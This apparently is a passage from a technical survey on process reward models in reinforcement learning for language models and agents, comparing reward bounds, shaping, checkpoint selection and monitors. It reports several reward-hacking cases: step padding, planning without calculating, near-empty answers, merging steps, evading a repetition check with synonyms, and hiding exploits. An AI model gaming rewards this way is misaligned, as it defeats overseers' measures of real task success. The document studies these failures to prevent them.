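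For step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the Delta rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0, so the last step receives only the outcome reward. The Delta rewards add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, because the second and third scores cancel. With $\eta=0.7$, a value chosen for this example, Clip gives 0, 0, 0 and −0.1.

Suppose the policy inserts twenty more steps before the last one:

| Solution | Sum of raw scores | Clip | Delta |
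|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 3.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| With 20 nonsense steps scored 0.15 | 6.0 | −11.1 | 0.9 |
| With 20 repeated steps scored 0.8 | 19.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

Neither kind of padding raises the total under Clip or Delta, and Clip also penalizes the nonsense.

Both bounds kept training stable. The table shows accuracy on MATH when the model gives its most likely answer and when it samples one at random:

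| Reward | Most likely answer | Sampled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With raw scores, after one pass | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Most of the improvement over raw scores therefore comes from recovering the accuracy lost by training on them. The combination beat the outcome reward by 0.86 points, or 43 of the 5,000 test problems, and Gao and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also tried the combination on five other models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Across all six models, the difference from outcome-only training ranged from −0.42 to +0.86 points for the most likely answer and from +0.4 to +1.8 points for sampled answers.

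A theorem in the paper suggests why combining the two might help. Under Delta, the rewards from step $k$ onward sum to $p_k$ plus the outcome reward, or just the outcome reward if step $k$ is the last. Training therefore credits each step with its own score, not the scores of later steps. This suits a PRM that predicts success and resembles Choudhury's objective for agents.

Delta leaves a small incentive not to finish. If a filler step scores 0.8 and doesn't affect the answer, writing it earns 0.8 more than ending the solution there, and the same choice comes up again at the next step. The total for the whole solution doesn't change, because the filler also lowers the previous step's reward by 0.8, but PPO doesn't count that loss against the filler. Applying Clip first removes the incentive, since no clipped score is above zero. The incentive seems to have been weak in practice, because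 training with Delta alone was also stable.

### Valuing a solution by its worst step

When a PRM picks the best of several finished solutions, researchers usually rank each solution by its lowest step score. PURE, the method in *Stop Summation*, uses the same rule for training. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(p_t,\dots,p_K)&t\le w\\ 0&t>w\end{cases}$$

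An extra step can lower the minimum but can't raise it. In the four-step example, every step gets a return of 0.6.

To avoid rewriting the training code, PURE multiplies each score by a weight and then sums as usual:

$$r_k=\frac{e^{-p_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{-p_j/T}}\;p_k$$

With $T=0.1$, the value used in the main experiments, the four scores give a total of 0.65, close to the minimum. Qiao and colleagues use almost the same formula to combine the heads of an ensemble, whereas here it combines the steps of a solution.

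The main runs trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems, with a PRM built from Lightman and colleagues' human labels. With summed scores, training collapsed at update 25, even when some of the problems also had verified answers. By update 80, the average over five benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. With the worst-step rule, training stayed stable until about update 270. Then verified accuracy fell sharply while the PRM's reward rose, as happened in every experiment that used only the PRM. When a random tenth of the problems also had a verified outcome reward, training remained stable.

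The table gives the average accuracy of the best saved version of each policy, with and without the benchmark AMC23:

| Training reward | Five benchmarks | Without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Verified answers for all problems | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| PRM, worst step | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| PRM, worst step, and verified answers for a tenth | 53.3% | 46.0% |

Nearly all of the final version's lead comes from nine more correct answers on AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The evidence for stability is stronger than the evidence for higher accuracy. The PRM did speed up learning, and policies trained with it needed about 30% as many updates to match the accuracy of policies trained on verified answers alone.

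*Stop Summation* also describes how a policy trained on summed scores exploited them by planning without solving. Asked to compute a trigonometric expression, it wrote seven steps about which identities to apply and never put in the numbers. The planning steps had high scores while the calculations sometimes contained errors, so summing made planning more likely and calculating less likely. The worst-step rule instead made every step of a faulty solution less likely, with the largest reduction at the first error.

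Another policy wrote everything as a single step. PURE compares each solution with others to the same problem, and an early version subtracted their average step reward once for every step, so solutions with more steps lost more reward. If that average is 0.1 and two solutions both have a worst-step value of 0.6, a three-step solution keeps 0.3 and a ten-step solution gets −0.4. The policy therefore stopped writing the blank lines that separated its steps, which left the PRM only one step to score. Subtracting a baseline per token, scaled by the maximum length, avoided this.

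*ExpRL* (2026) reports a similar change after training on process rewards, with most answers containing at most one of the markers that divide reasoning into steps. The likely cause there was a length penalty, since the markers remained after training without it. So in mathematics the policy controls where its steps begin and end. An agent has less control because the environment divides its work into turns, though it may be able to put several commands into one turn.

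The PRM-only runs eventually collapsed because the policy learned to give almost empty answers, such as "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text so far, so "Thank you." scores high as an opening that contains no mistake. The worst-step rule doesn't prevent this, because the minimum of one high score is high. Also rewarding verified answers helps, since an empty answer never solves the problem, but it was not always enough. In another run, with doubled process rewards, the checker accepted long, repetitive answers as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

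### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A stricter aim is to add step rewards in a form that can't change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping does this with a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that estimates how promising a situation is. The added reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount for later rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the best policies unchanged. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that tasks of finite length need a potential of zero at the end, and that the potential may change during training. A developer could therefore use a PRM's success estimate as the potential and still retrain the PRM. The potential can also depend on the agent's whole history, according to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), provided that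 it is bounded and the discount in $F$ matches the one in the return.

Suppose the estimated chance of success is 0.2 at the start of the mug task, 0.5 once the agent has found the mug and 0.8 once the mug is hot. With no discount, finding the mug and heating it each give a shaping reward of 0.3, and the final move to a potential of zero gives −0.8. The shaping rewards add up to −0.2 for every complete attempt, whatever the agent did in between. "Examine mug 2" leaves the estimate at 0.5 and earns nothing, and if the agent puts the mug down and picks it up again, the loss and the gain cancel. From any point on, the remaining shaping rewards add up to minus the current estimate, which depends only on the history so far, so their sum is the same whichever action the agent takes next.

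Delta looks similar but differs in this respect, since a step's reward depends on the score of the step after it. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, looked for corrections that work with an ordinary PRM and do preserve the best policy. Their simpler method subtracts the average score of the whole solution from each step:

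$$r_k=p_k-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j$$

Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 become 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. The new scores always sum to zero, so a solution's total reward equals its outcome reward.

Their other method, ADOPS (action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping), adjusts the scores only where they would give a wrong solution a higher total reward than a correct one. Let $U^*$ be the highest sum of PRM scores obtainable from a given situation. If a correct solution has a lower sum, ADOPS raises it to $U^*$. If necessary, it also lowers a wrong solution's sum to just below $1+U^*$. A correct solution gets a further 1 from the outcome reward, so its total is always higher. For example, suppose the PRM scores sum to 6 for a correct solution and 12 for a wrong one. Without ADOPS, the correct solution's total reward is 7, which is less than the wrong one's 12. With $U^*=12$, ADOPS raises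 the correct solution's total to 13.

Forbes and colleagues tested the methods on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions, in which each line of reasoning has a label of 1 or −1. They computed every solution's total reward and checked whether it had the highest total for its question, counting ties:

| Reward | Correct, highest | Correct, not highest | Wrong, highest | Wrong, not highest |
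|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| Average subtracted | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

Delta left more false positives (wrong solutions with the highest total) than the raw labels did, 13.5% against 3.2%. But Delta also produces many more ties, because its total depends only on the first line's label and the outcome. Among solutions with the highest total, the share that were wrong fell from 30% with the raw labels to 21% with Delta. The false positives also depend on the weights, since changing the first label shifts the total by 2, while a correct answer appears to add only 1. With Gao and colleagues' weight of 5 for a correct answer and scores between 0 and 1, no wrong solution could outrank a correct one under Delta.

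Forbes and colleagues analyzed stored solutions and didn't train a policy on any of these rewards. The average-subtracted scores always sum to zero because of how they are calculated, but PPO usually credits a step only with the rewards from that step onward. Suppose three steps have scored 0.6 each and the policy adds a filler step that scores 0.9. The average rises to 0.675, so the filler's reward is 0.225 and each earlier step's reward drops from 0 to −0.075. The total is still zero, but PPO would credit the filler with its gain and not with the earlier steps' losses. Training may therefore still encourage padding unless the code accounts for those losses.

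Ranking correct solutions above wrong ones is not enough to prevent padding within the wrong ones. *Cliff* (2026) gives partial credit for the part of a wrong solution before its first mistake, and derives a separate condition for each goal. Keeping correct solutions ahead required a weight below about 0.3 on the partial credit. Ensuring that a wrong solution never gained from a longer valid part required a weight so close to zero that the main experiments set it to zero. According to the paper, a longer valid part is a problem only when the added steps are padding rather than progress.

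### Applying these bounds to agents

Published tests of Clip, the worst-step rule or ADOPS on multi-turn agents are hard to find, so any account of how they would behave there is mostly inference. ADOPS has the clearest limit, because Forbes and colleagues simplified it by assuming that the policy's own text fully determines each situation. That is true of a written solution but not of an agent whose environment responds unpredictably.

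Suppose one search strategy finds the mug in 60% of attempts, and its failed attempts end quickly with a PRM total of 1. Another succeeds in 50% of attempts, and when it fails, the agent wanders and collects a PRM total of 5. If $U^*=5$, every success is worth 6 after the correction. The better strategy averages $0.6\times6+0.4\times1=4.0$ and the worse one $0.5\times6+0.5\times5=5.5$. Every success still scores higher than every failure, but the agent learns the strategy that succeeds less often. Subtracting the average avoids this problem because it leaves the total equal to the outcome in every attempt.

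Clip may train an agent to give up. Its rewards are never positive, so an agent can avoid further deductions only by taking better steps or stopping. Gao and colleagues chose the threshold so that most steps in a solution would have no deduction. But if the PRM estimates the chance of success and the task is hard, even sensible actions may score only 0.4. With $\eta=0.7$, the deduction is 0.3 per turn. Over twenty turns the agent would lose 6, more than the reward of 5 for succeeding, so it would do better to end the episode at once. Adding Delta after Clip would prevent the deductions from accumulating.

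Related work makes this worry plausible. *PRPO* (2026) proposes that training on process rewards alone causes a premature collapse when below-average rewards early in a response outweigh a later gain. For instance, ten steps that each score 0.05 below average would outweigh a later step that scores 0.3 above it. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), agents that navigate software screens learned to choose "complete" too early. Their reward depended mainly on the final turn, so the result shows how readily agents learn to stop but is weak evidence about Clip.

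A worst-step rule seems poorly suited to tasks in which agents can recover from mistakes. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes an ALFWorld agent that examined the same fridge 15 times in a row, then found the apple it needed and completed the task in 34 turns. Under PURE's rule, one of the useless turns would probably determine the value of the whole attempt. Every turn after the worst one would have a return of zero, so the agent would get no credit from the PRM for recovering. Any single PRM error would also have a large effect, which *VeriGate* (2026) identifies as a weakness of all methods that reduce a solution's step scores to one number.

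The rule fits even less well with a PRM that estimates the chance of success. In an attempt that goes well, the scores might be 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The first step then has the lowest score only because the task was hard at the start, and the three steps that made progress get no reward.

### Bounds that agent developers have tried

The closest thing to a clipped PRM in published agent training is the step reward in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A language model reads each finished attempt and marks when the agent completes, breaks or repairs a subgoal. A fixed formula turns these marks into a measure of progress between 0 and 1. While a subgoal is broken, the subgoals that depend on it count for less. The step reward is the change in progress, clipped in most runs to between −0.3 and 0.3.

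Clipping can let an agent gain reward by undoing its work and redoing it, which is impossible when rewards are neither clipped nor discounted. For example, if a mistake lowers progress by 0.6, clipping might limit the penalty to 0.3. An agent that then recovers in three turns of 0.2 each still earns the full 0.6, so it gains 0.3 each time it repeats the cycle. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that clipping can stop losses and gains from cancelling, and they don't claim that their reward preserves the best policy. On ALFWorld, their agents' success rate was up to 10 points higher than that of agents trained with the same budget using GiGPO, a method that compares actions taken from the same situation. That comparison tests the whole method and doesn't isolate the effect of clipping.

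Other evidence also favours rewarding changes in progress. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) compared using a progress estimate as the reward with using the difference between successive estimates. With the estimate itself, the total reward kept rising while the success rate rose and then fell. Using the difference worked much better. Xi and colleagues used their PRM, which also measures progress, to train a three-billion-parameter agent with PPO on two text games, BabyAI and TextCraft. Training was more stable than with the other reward models they tried, although the PRMs also differed in other ways.

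Exact potential-based shaping can fail to help on hard tasks. If every attempt fails, all of them have the same total reward, so a method that compares whole attempts learns nothing from them. *Tev* (2026) deliberately gives up the guarantee of exact shaping to avoid this. It rewards agents for the change in a progress measure that reaches 1 only when the task's checker passes, so a failed attempt that gets further earns more, but any success earns more than any failure. As with ADOPS, this ranking doesn't ensure that agents that succeed more often have a higher average reward. An agent that always gets to 0.9 and never finishes earns more on average than one that succeeds in 60% of attempts and makes no progress in the rest. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar compromise for web agents, on the grounds that the true potentials are unknown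 in such complex environments.

Rewards for changes in progress also don't penalize idle turns unless later rewards are discounted. *ProCredit* (2026) calculates that with a discount factor of 0.95, each idle turn reduces the credit that earlier turns receive for later rewards by 5%. But the discount depends only on the number of turns, so a necessary turn reduces that credit as much as an idle one.

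Developers have also capped or removed the positive part of the reward. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) trains agents whose other rewards depend partly on a language model's judgment. An agent could rerun the same test command several times to appear to be fixing and retrying. The method adds a reward of −1 for patterns such as repeated or empty commands and 0 for everything else, so the agent can't gain from this reward by taking more steps. It resembles Clip, except that programmed checks decide what to penalize. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025) limits how many search calls can earn credit for finding something new and penalizes redundant calls even when the final answer is correct.

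Zhao and colleagues' video-editing agent stopped finishing its work even though they never added up its step rewards over turns. They compared each turn's score only with the scores at the same turn in other attempts, so the agent did not build up credit the way Gao and colleagues' policy did. Capping the sum of step rewards would therefore not have been enough to prevent the failure.

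## Stopping training at a held-out checkpoint

The video editor that stopped finishing its work suggests that bounding the step reward may not be enough. Held-out checkpoint selection leaves the reward unchanged and limits how long the policy trains on it. In the chat experiments, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. But selecting a checkpoint lets a developer measure real success directly, without having to guess a coefficient in advance.

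### Three sets of tasks

Before training, the developer divides the tasks into three sets. The policy trains on the first. At regular intervals, the training code saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, which attempts every task in the second set. The developer keeps the checkpoint that completes the most tasks, runs it on the third set, and reports its success rate there.

ALFWorld has 139 test games that resemble the training games and 134 that come from outside the training distribution. A developer could select a checkpoint using the 139 and confirm the choice on the 134. But a lower score on the second group could mean either that those games are harder or that the checkpoint scored well on the first group by chance.

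Choudhury selects only between iterations. Each iteration trains for 400 updates and passes its final checkpoint to the next, and the algorithm returns whichever of these checkpoints did best on validation data. This guards against an iteration that made the agent worse overall, but not against a decline within an iteration. In the run where success fell from 82% to 70%, the final checkpoint came well after the peak, so keeping the better policy would have required saving an earlier checkpoint.

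The second set has to be scored by real success, because the same PRM's scores on held-out tasks don't reveal overoptimization. Held-out tasks can show that a policy has memorized its training tasks, but the PRM also makes errors on new tasks. If it overrates "examine mug 2" in a training kitchen, it will probably overrate "examine mug 5" in a new one, so a policy that exploits this error scores well in both. In Choudhury's run, selecting checkpoints by the PRM's score on validation data would have favoured the later, worse ones.

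With PPO or GRPO, the agent usually attempts whole tasks during training, so a developer with a program that checks outcomes can log the success rate without running extra attempts or using it as a reward. *Stop Summation* did this in its PRM-only mathematics runs and found that verified accuracy fell at update 270. Each update used eight answers to each of 64 problems. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 2 points if all 512 answers are independent, and about 6 if the eight answers to a problem always agree. The agent can succeed on training tasks by memorizing them, so this log doesn't replace the second set. This logging isn't possible in Choudhury's third stage, because the policy responds to stored histories without playing the game.

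### The statistics of choosing a checkpoint

If a checkpoint has a true success rate of $p$ and attempts $n$ tasks, the standard error of its measured success rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p=0.82$ and $n=134$, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points. If the errors of the two measurements are independent, the standard error of the difference is 5.2 points, so a fall from 82% to 70% is about 2.3 standard errors.

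Testing both checkpoints on the same tasks usually makes the comparison more precise, since a hard game tends to be hard for both. Suppose the earlier checkpoint wins 22 games that the later one loses, and loses 6 that the later one wins. The net difference is 16 games, or 12 percentage points. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time.

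On a set of 134 tasks, a two-point difference amounts to fewer than three tasks. If errors are independent, a checkpoint that is really two points worse would come out ahead about a third of the time. Each checkpoint would have to attempt about 3,000 tasks before a two-point difference equalled two standard errors. Running the same 134 tasks repeatedly reduces the noise from the agent's random choices, but not the noise from having so few tasks.

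Choosing the highest score also inflates it. Suppose several checkpoints all have a true success rate of 82%. The best measured score will then usually be above 82%, by the following average amounts:

| Checkpoints | Independent errors | Errors with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 4 | 3.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 8 | 4.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 5.9 points | 4.1 points |

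Errors are normally correlated when all the checkpoints attempt the same tasks, so 4.7 points is close to a worst case for eight checkpoints. The choice of checkpoint does no harm here because they are all equally good. Only the reported number is wrong, and testing the chosen checkpoint on the third set corrects it on average.

*Stop Summation* reports the best saved checkpoint of each run, apparently without a separate set to confirm the choice. A run of 500 updates with a save every 50 gives ten candidates. Two of the five equally weighted benchmarks, AMC23 and AIME24, are also small, so one more correct answer among AIME24's 30 problems raises the average by two-thirds of a point. Comparisons between the paper's training methods are safer than the scores, since every method benefited from the same kind of selection.

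When several checkpoints have similar scores, one reasonable choice is the earliest one within a standard error of the best. If three successive checkpoints score 79%, 82% and 81%, and the standard error is at least 3 points, this rule selects the first. It may give up a small real gain, but the agent has had less time to learn exploits that the held-out tasks don't reveal.

### The cost in environment turns

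Choudhury's agents took 12.6 to 14.9 actions per game on average, so testing one checkpoint on 134 games takes about 1,700 to 2,000 turns, and at most 4,020 because each game is limited to 30 turns. Testing eight checkpoints takes about 15,000 turns, which adds roughly a tenth to the 140,000 or so needed to collect 10,000 trajectories for one iteration.

These figures suggest that measuring success, which Choudhury calls difficult at scale, is practical in ALFWorld, at least for detecting large declines. Detecting two-point differences would be less practical, because testing eight checkpoints on 3,000 tasks each would take about 336,000 turns, more than twice as many as the training data contains. Tests also take much longer when each turn runs a long program or a person has to judge the result.

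An agent that is getting worse may take longer to test. After training with a fixed weight on the step rewards, the video editor would need about 6,700 turns to attempt each of its 81 test tasks once, compared with about 3,700 after training on outcomes alone. A developer can shorten testing by running every checkpoint on a small set of tasks and only the best two or three on a larger set.

### How often to save and test

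The runs in *Stop Summation* went wrong at very different times. The table shows what a save every 50 updates, the paper's standard interval, would preserve in each case:

| Training reward | First sign of trouble | Last save before it |
|---|---|---|
| Summed step scores | Update 25 | None |
| Worst step, PRM only | Update 270 | Update 250 |
| Worst step, doubled process rewards and verified answers | Update 361 | Update 350 |

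In the first case, the developer would have only the untrained model to go back to. In the third, training collapsed at update 365, four updates after the first sign. No practical testing schedule would catch that sign in time to prevent the collapse, but the developer would lose only the progress made since update 350.

Saving a checkpoint takes much less compute than testing it. A policy with three billion parameters takes about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving it every 10 updates over a run of 400 updates produces 40 copies and takes about 240 gigabytes. The developer could test every fifth copy and go back to the others only around a peak or a sudden fall in the score. Testing all 40 would take more turns and increase the upward bias in the best score.

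Stopping at the first fall in success can be a mistake. In Choudhury's low-data experiment, the success rate dropped from 64% to 32% before rising again. His discussion of exploration also says the first iteration needed more than 500 updates before success rose sharply, although another part of the paper gives that iteration only 400. A rule that ended training after 100 updates without improvement could have missed most of the gain in such a run. Training for longer and choosing a checkpoint afterwards uses more compute, but the earlier policies remain available.

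### A stopping rule that uses only the proxy reward

In principle, a developer can also decide when to stop without measuring success during training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule for cases where the developer knows a limit on how wrong the proxy reward can be. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

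Their argument is geometric. Let $\eta$ be a vector containing the policy's discounted visit count for each state-action pair, and let $R$ be the vector of proxy rewards for the same pairs. The expected total reward is $\eta\cdot R$, so training to maximize it means moving $\eta$ as far as possible in the direction of $R$.

The true reward is another vector. Let $\theta$ be the angle between it and the proxy, after removing the parts of both that don't affect how policies compare. When $\theta = 0$, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

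At first, training can move $\eta$ straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if $\theta$ is below 90°. But probabilities can't be negative, so the possible values of $\eta$ form a region with flat sides. When $\eta$ reaches a side, it has to turn and move along that side. The new direction still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true one.

Suppose training is now moving at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of $\varphi+\theta$ to the movement. It falls if this angle exceeds 90°, which is the same as $\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$. The proxy reward rises by $\|R\|\cos\varphi$ per unit of movement, so the rule is to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

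$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1})-J(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\|}<\sin(\theta)\,\|R\|$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $R$ is the proxy vector after the same removal. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round.) With $\theta=30°$, training stops once the proxy reward rises at less than half the rate it would have if nothing obstructed the movement. A move at 50° to the proxy is acceptable, because $\cos 50°\approx0.64$. A move at 65° is not, because $\cos 65°\approx0.42$ and the true reward could be at 95° to the movement.

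Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grid worlds and other small environments, the largest with 512 states. Across 30,400 combinations of environment, reward and settings, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops training as soon as *any* true reward within the angle $\theta$ would start to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. The loss tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

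If the developer sets $\theta$ too high, training merely stops too early, but if $\theta$ is too low, the guarantee fails and the policy may end up as bad as one trained without the rule.

This requirement is hard to meet for a PRM because the angle depends on errors in every situation the agent could reach, including those missing from any test set. Accuracy on stored trajectories is therefore a poor substitute. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgments of the true reward to estimate the angle, but a developer with enough of those judgments could use them to choose a checkpoint directly.

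Measuring the change in $\eta$ is also hard for a language agent, because two attempts rarely share a long history. Suppose a developer runs the *same* policy in two batches of 100 attempts, where each attempt has 12 turns and no history occurs twice. Without discounting, the estimated distance between the batches is $\sqrt{2\times1{,}200}/100\approx0.49$, although the true distance is zero. This overestimate makes the proxy's gain per unit of movement look too small, so training may stop unnecessarily. Grouping histories into broad situations would reduce the noise, but the guarantee would then not cover PRM errors that vary within a group.

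### Cheap signs between success checks

The number of steps is the easiest sign to record. Gao and colleagues' policy padded its solutions to more than 140 steps, while policies in *Stop Summation* cut theirs to one step or none, so a change in either direction can indicate a problem. A drop can also indicate progress, as in Choudhury's main runs, where the agent needed fewer actions as it improved.

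*Stop Summation* also tracked several other signs in its run with doubled process rewards: the length of answers, the share cut off by the length limit, and a repetition score based on how much of an answer's text recurs later in the same answer. Before update 360, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, and training remained stable. At update 361, some of the answers accepted by the checker were also cut off or highly repetitive for the first time, and training collapsed at update 365. The useful warning therefore came only from separating accepted answers from rejected ones, which requires an outcome check.

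Using the repetition score to correct the reward did not help much. When highly repetitive answers no longer earned the reward for being correct, the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the score doesn't detect. A warning sign can therefore stop working once it becomes part of the reward. *SimHack* (2026) raises the same concern about coding agents, whose training may encourage them to hide an exploit when developers try to stop it.

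KL divergence is easy to log, but no threshold works across setups, because a policy can exploit the reward model at a small divergence or still be learning something useful at a large one. The spread of an ensemble's scores may be a better signal for when to stop, because it grew during training in Coste and colleagues' chat experiments.

### Signs inside the reward model and the policy

A reward model's internal representation of an answer may reveal more than its score. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a chat reward model, InfoRM, that compresses each answer into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers. The training loss rewards the vector for predicting human preferences and penalizes it for retaining other information about the answer. They then measured how far each answer $s$ lies from the answers of the policy before reinforcement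 learning:

$$D^2=(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean vector of the earlier answers and $\Sigma$ is their covariance, so a deviation counts for more in directions where those answers varied little. If the vectors are normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution. For vectors of 128 numbers, it averages 128, and only 1% of ordinary answers exceed about 168. The warning sign is the share of new answers above that threshold, which Miao and colleagues call the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, or MOP.

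During training with an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. In plots for four language models and 15 datasets, answers GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking were mostly outliers, while normal answers stayed close to the earlier ones. On Llama2-7B, early stopping based on MOP gave better win rates than training with a KL penalty. Using MOP to choose InfoRM's compression weight gave 0.1, which also did best in separate comparisons of answer quality.

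The evidence is weaker for subtle exploits. GPT-4 labelled an answer as hacking if it was repetitive, overcautious or off-topic, which are all fairly easy to notice. The plots show a clear separation, but they don't show how often the method would miss new kinds of exploit. The method also needs the compressed representation, since outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. A developer could still train InfoRM separately and use it to monitor a policy that learns from another reward model.

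For an agent, the comparison would have to cover individual steps, and a 1% threshold would flag many long trajectories that are normal. If ordinary steps exceed the threshold independently, a normal 30-step trajectory has a $1-0.99^{30}\approx26\%$ chance of containing at least one outlier. The share of outlying steps is therefore a better measure than the share of trajectories that contain one. But the share of outlying steps may also rise when the agent improves, because progress leads it into unfamiliar situations.

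*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) looks for reward hacking in the policy's internal activations. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break these activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and trains simple classifiers on those features. The classifiers give a signal for each token, which often showed signs of reward hacking before the final output did. However, the patterns differed between models, and the experiments used one reward-hacking benchmark and a small range of models. A classifier trained on known exploits may also miss a new one.

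There are few figures on how well any of these signs detects a decline in agents trained on PRMs. The closest come from *SimHack*, which predicts when an exploit will become dominant rather than detecting it as it happens. It learns from a handful of smaller coding runs and simulates the run a developer is planning. For training setups it had not seen, its prediction of the median onset was off by 11.3%, and its ranking of setups by onset had a 0.85 correlation with the actual ranking. Using the simulator to choose the order of training tasks let the researchers train for 96.6% longer without hacking.

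Such a forecast could help developers schedule the success checks. If it put the median onset at update 270, an error of 11.3% would be about 30 updates. To allow for variation between runs as well, a developer might test more often from about update 220. But the forecasts concern detectable exploits in coding environments, and a PRM's errors may be harder to recognize.

These signs are better used to trigger an extra success check than to end a run, because so little is known about their reliability. In ALFWorld, an extra check triggered by a false alarm would use about 2,000 turns. If success declined without these signs appearing, the next scheduled check could still detect it.

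## Updating the step reward or letting verified outcomes overrule it

KL penalties, ensembles, reward bounds and held-out checkpoints limit how far a policy can follow a flawed step reward, but they do not correct its flaws. Some training methods from 2025 and 2026 address these flaws more directly, either by updating the PRM as the agent changes or by using verified outcomes to determine when and how the PRM's scores count.

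### Updating the PRM together with the policy

Choudhury trained a new PRM only between iterations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) update their implicit PRM throughout training, using the same attempts that train the policy. They call the method iStar, but first released it as OPRL in *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*.

The agent attempts each task eight times, and an outcome check separates the successes from the failures. The PRM then trains on pairs of successful and failed attempts. It rewards each action by the log-ratio given at the start, which compares the PRM's probability for the action with that of the latest copy of the policy. For step $t$ of attempt $i$, the policy trains on the advantage

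$$A_{i,t}=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}+\alpha\,\frac{r_{i,t}-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The first part compares the outcomes of the eight attempts, and the second compares the step rewards of all their actions.

Suppose four of the eight attempts succeed, so the first part is 1 for successes and −1 for failures. With $\alpha=1$, if an action in a failed attempt has a step reward 1.5 standard deviations above average, its advantage is $-1 + 1.5 = 0.5$. Training then makes that action more likely, even though the attempt failed. This is useful if the PRM is right, but it means a bad outcome can't always overrule a high step reward.

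An implicit reward has a built-in limit. Once the policy gives an action the same probability as the PRM does, the log-ratio is zero, whereas an ordinary PRM would keep giving the action the same high score.

PRIME (Cui et al., 2025) introduced the idea of updating an implicit PRM alongside the policy, for tasks with a single answer, such as mathematics problems. It rewards every token instead of every step. Its loss requires outcomes that are either right or wrong, whereas iStar needs only a ranking of attempts.

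### iStar's results on three agent benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop, where the agent must buy a product that matches an instruction, and on VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle shown as images. The table gives average success rates over three runs with seven-billion-parameter models. RLOO is similar to GRPO but compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group.

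| Training | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 14.1% |
| Outcome reward only (RLOO) | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| PRIME | 81.5% | – |
| GiGPO | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

On WebShop, the standard deviations were 2.8 points for iStar and 3.9 for GiGPO, so the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. iStar's advantage on VisualSokoban is clearer. iStar also matched RLOO's final WebShop score in about half as many updates.

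The third benchmark, SOTOPIA, has no programmed check. The agent talks to another language model while pursuing a private goal, and GPT-4o rates how well it achieved the goal from 0 to 10. On hard scenarios, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model talking to itself scored 8.06 with iStar and 7.92 with GRPO alone. With GPT-4o as its partner, it scored 7.16 and 6.68. The paper reports these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

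The WebShop tests of iStar's components used single runs. Outcome rewards alone gave 76.6% success, and adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before normalization gave 81.3%. Rewarding each token gave 82.0%, close to PRIME, and the full method gave 89.1%. That last result was higher than iStar's three-run average, so these comparisons probably overstate the method's benefit.

Success depended heavily on the weight $\alpha$. It fell to 79.7% at $\alpha=0.5$ and to 78.1% at $\alpha=2$, which removes most of the gain over outcome rewards alone. An agent developer therefore still has to tune the step reward's weight.

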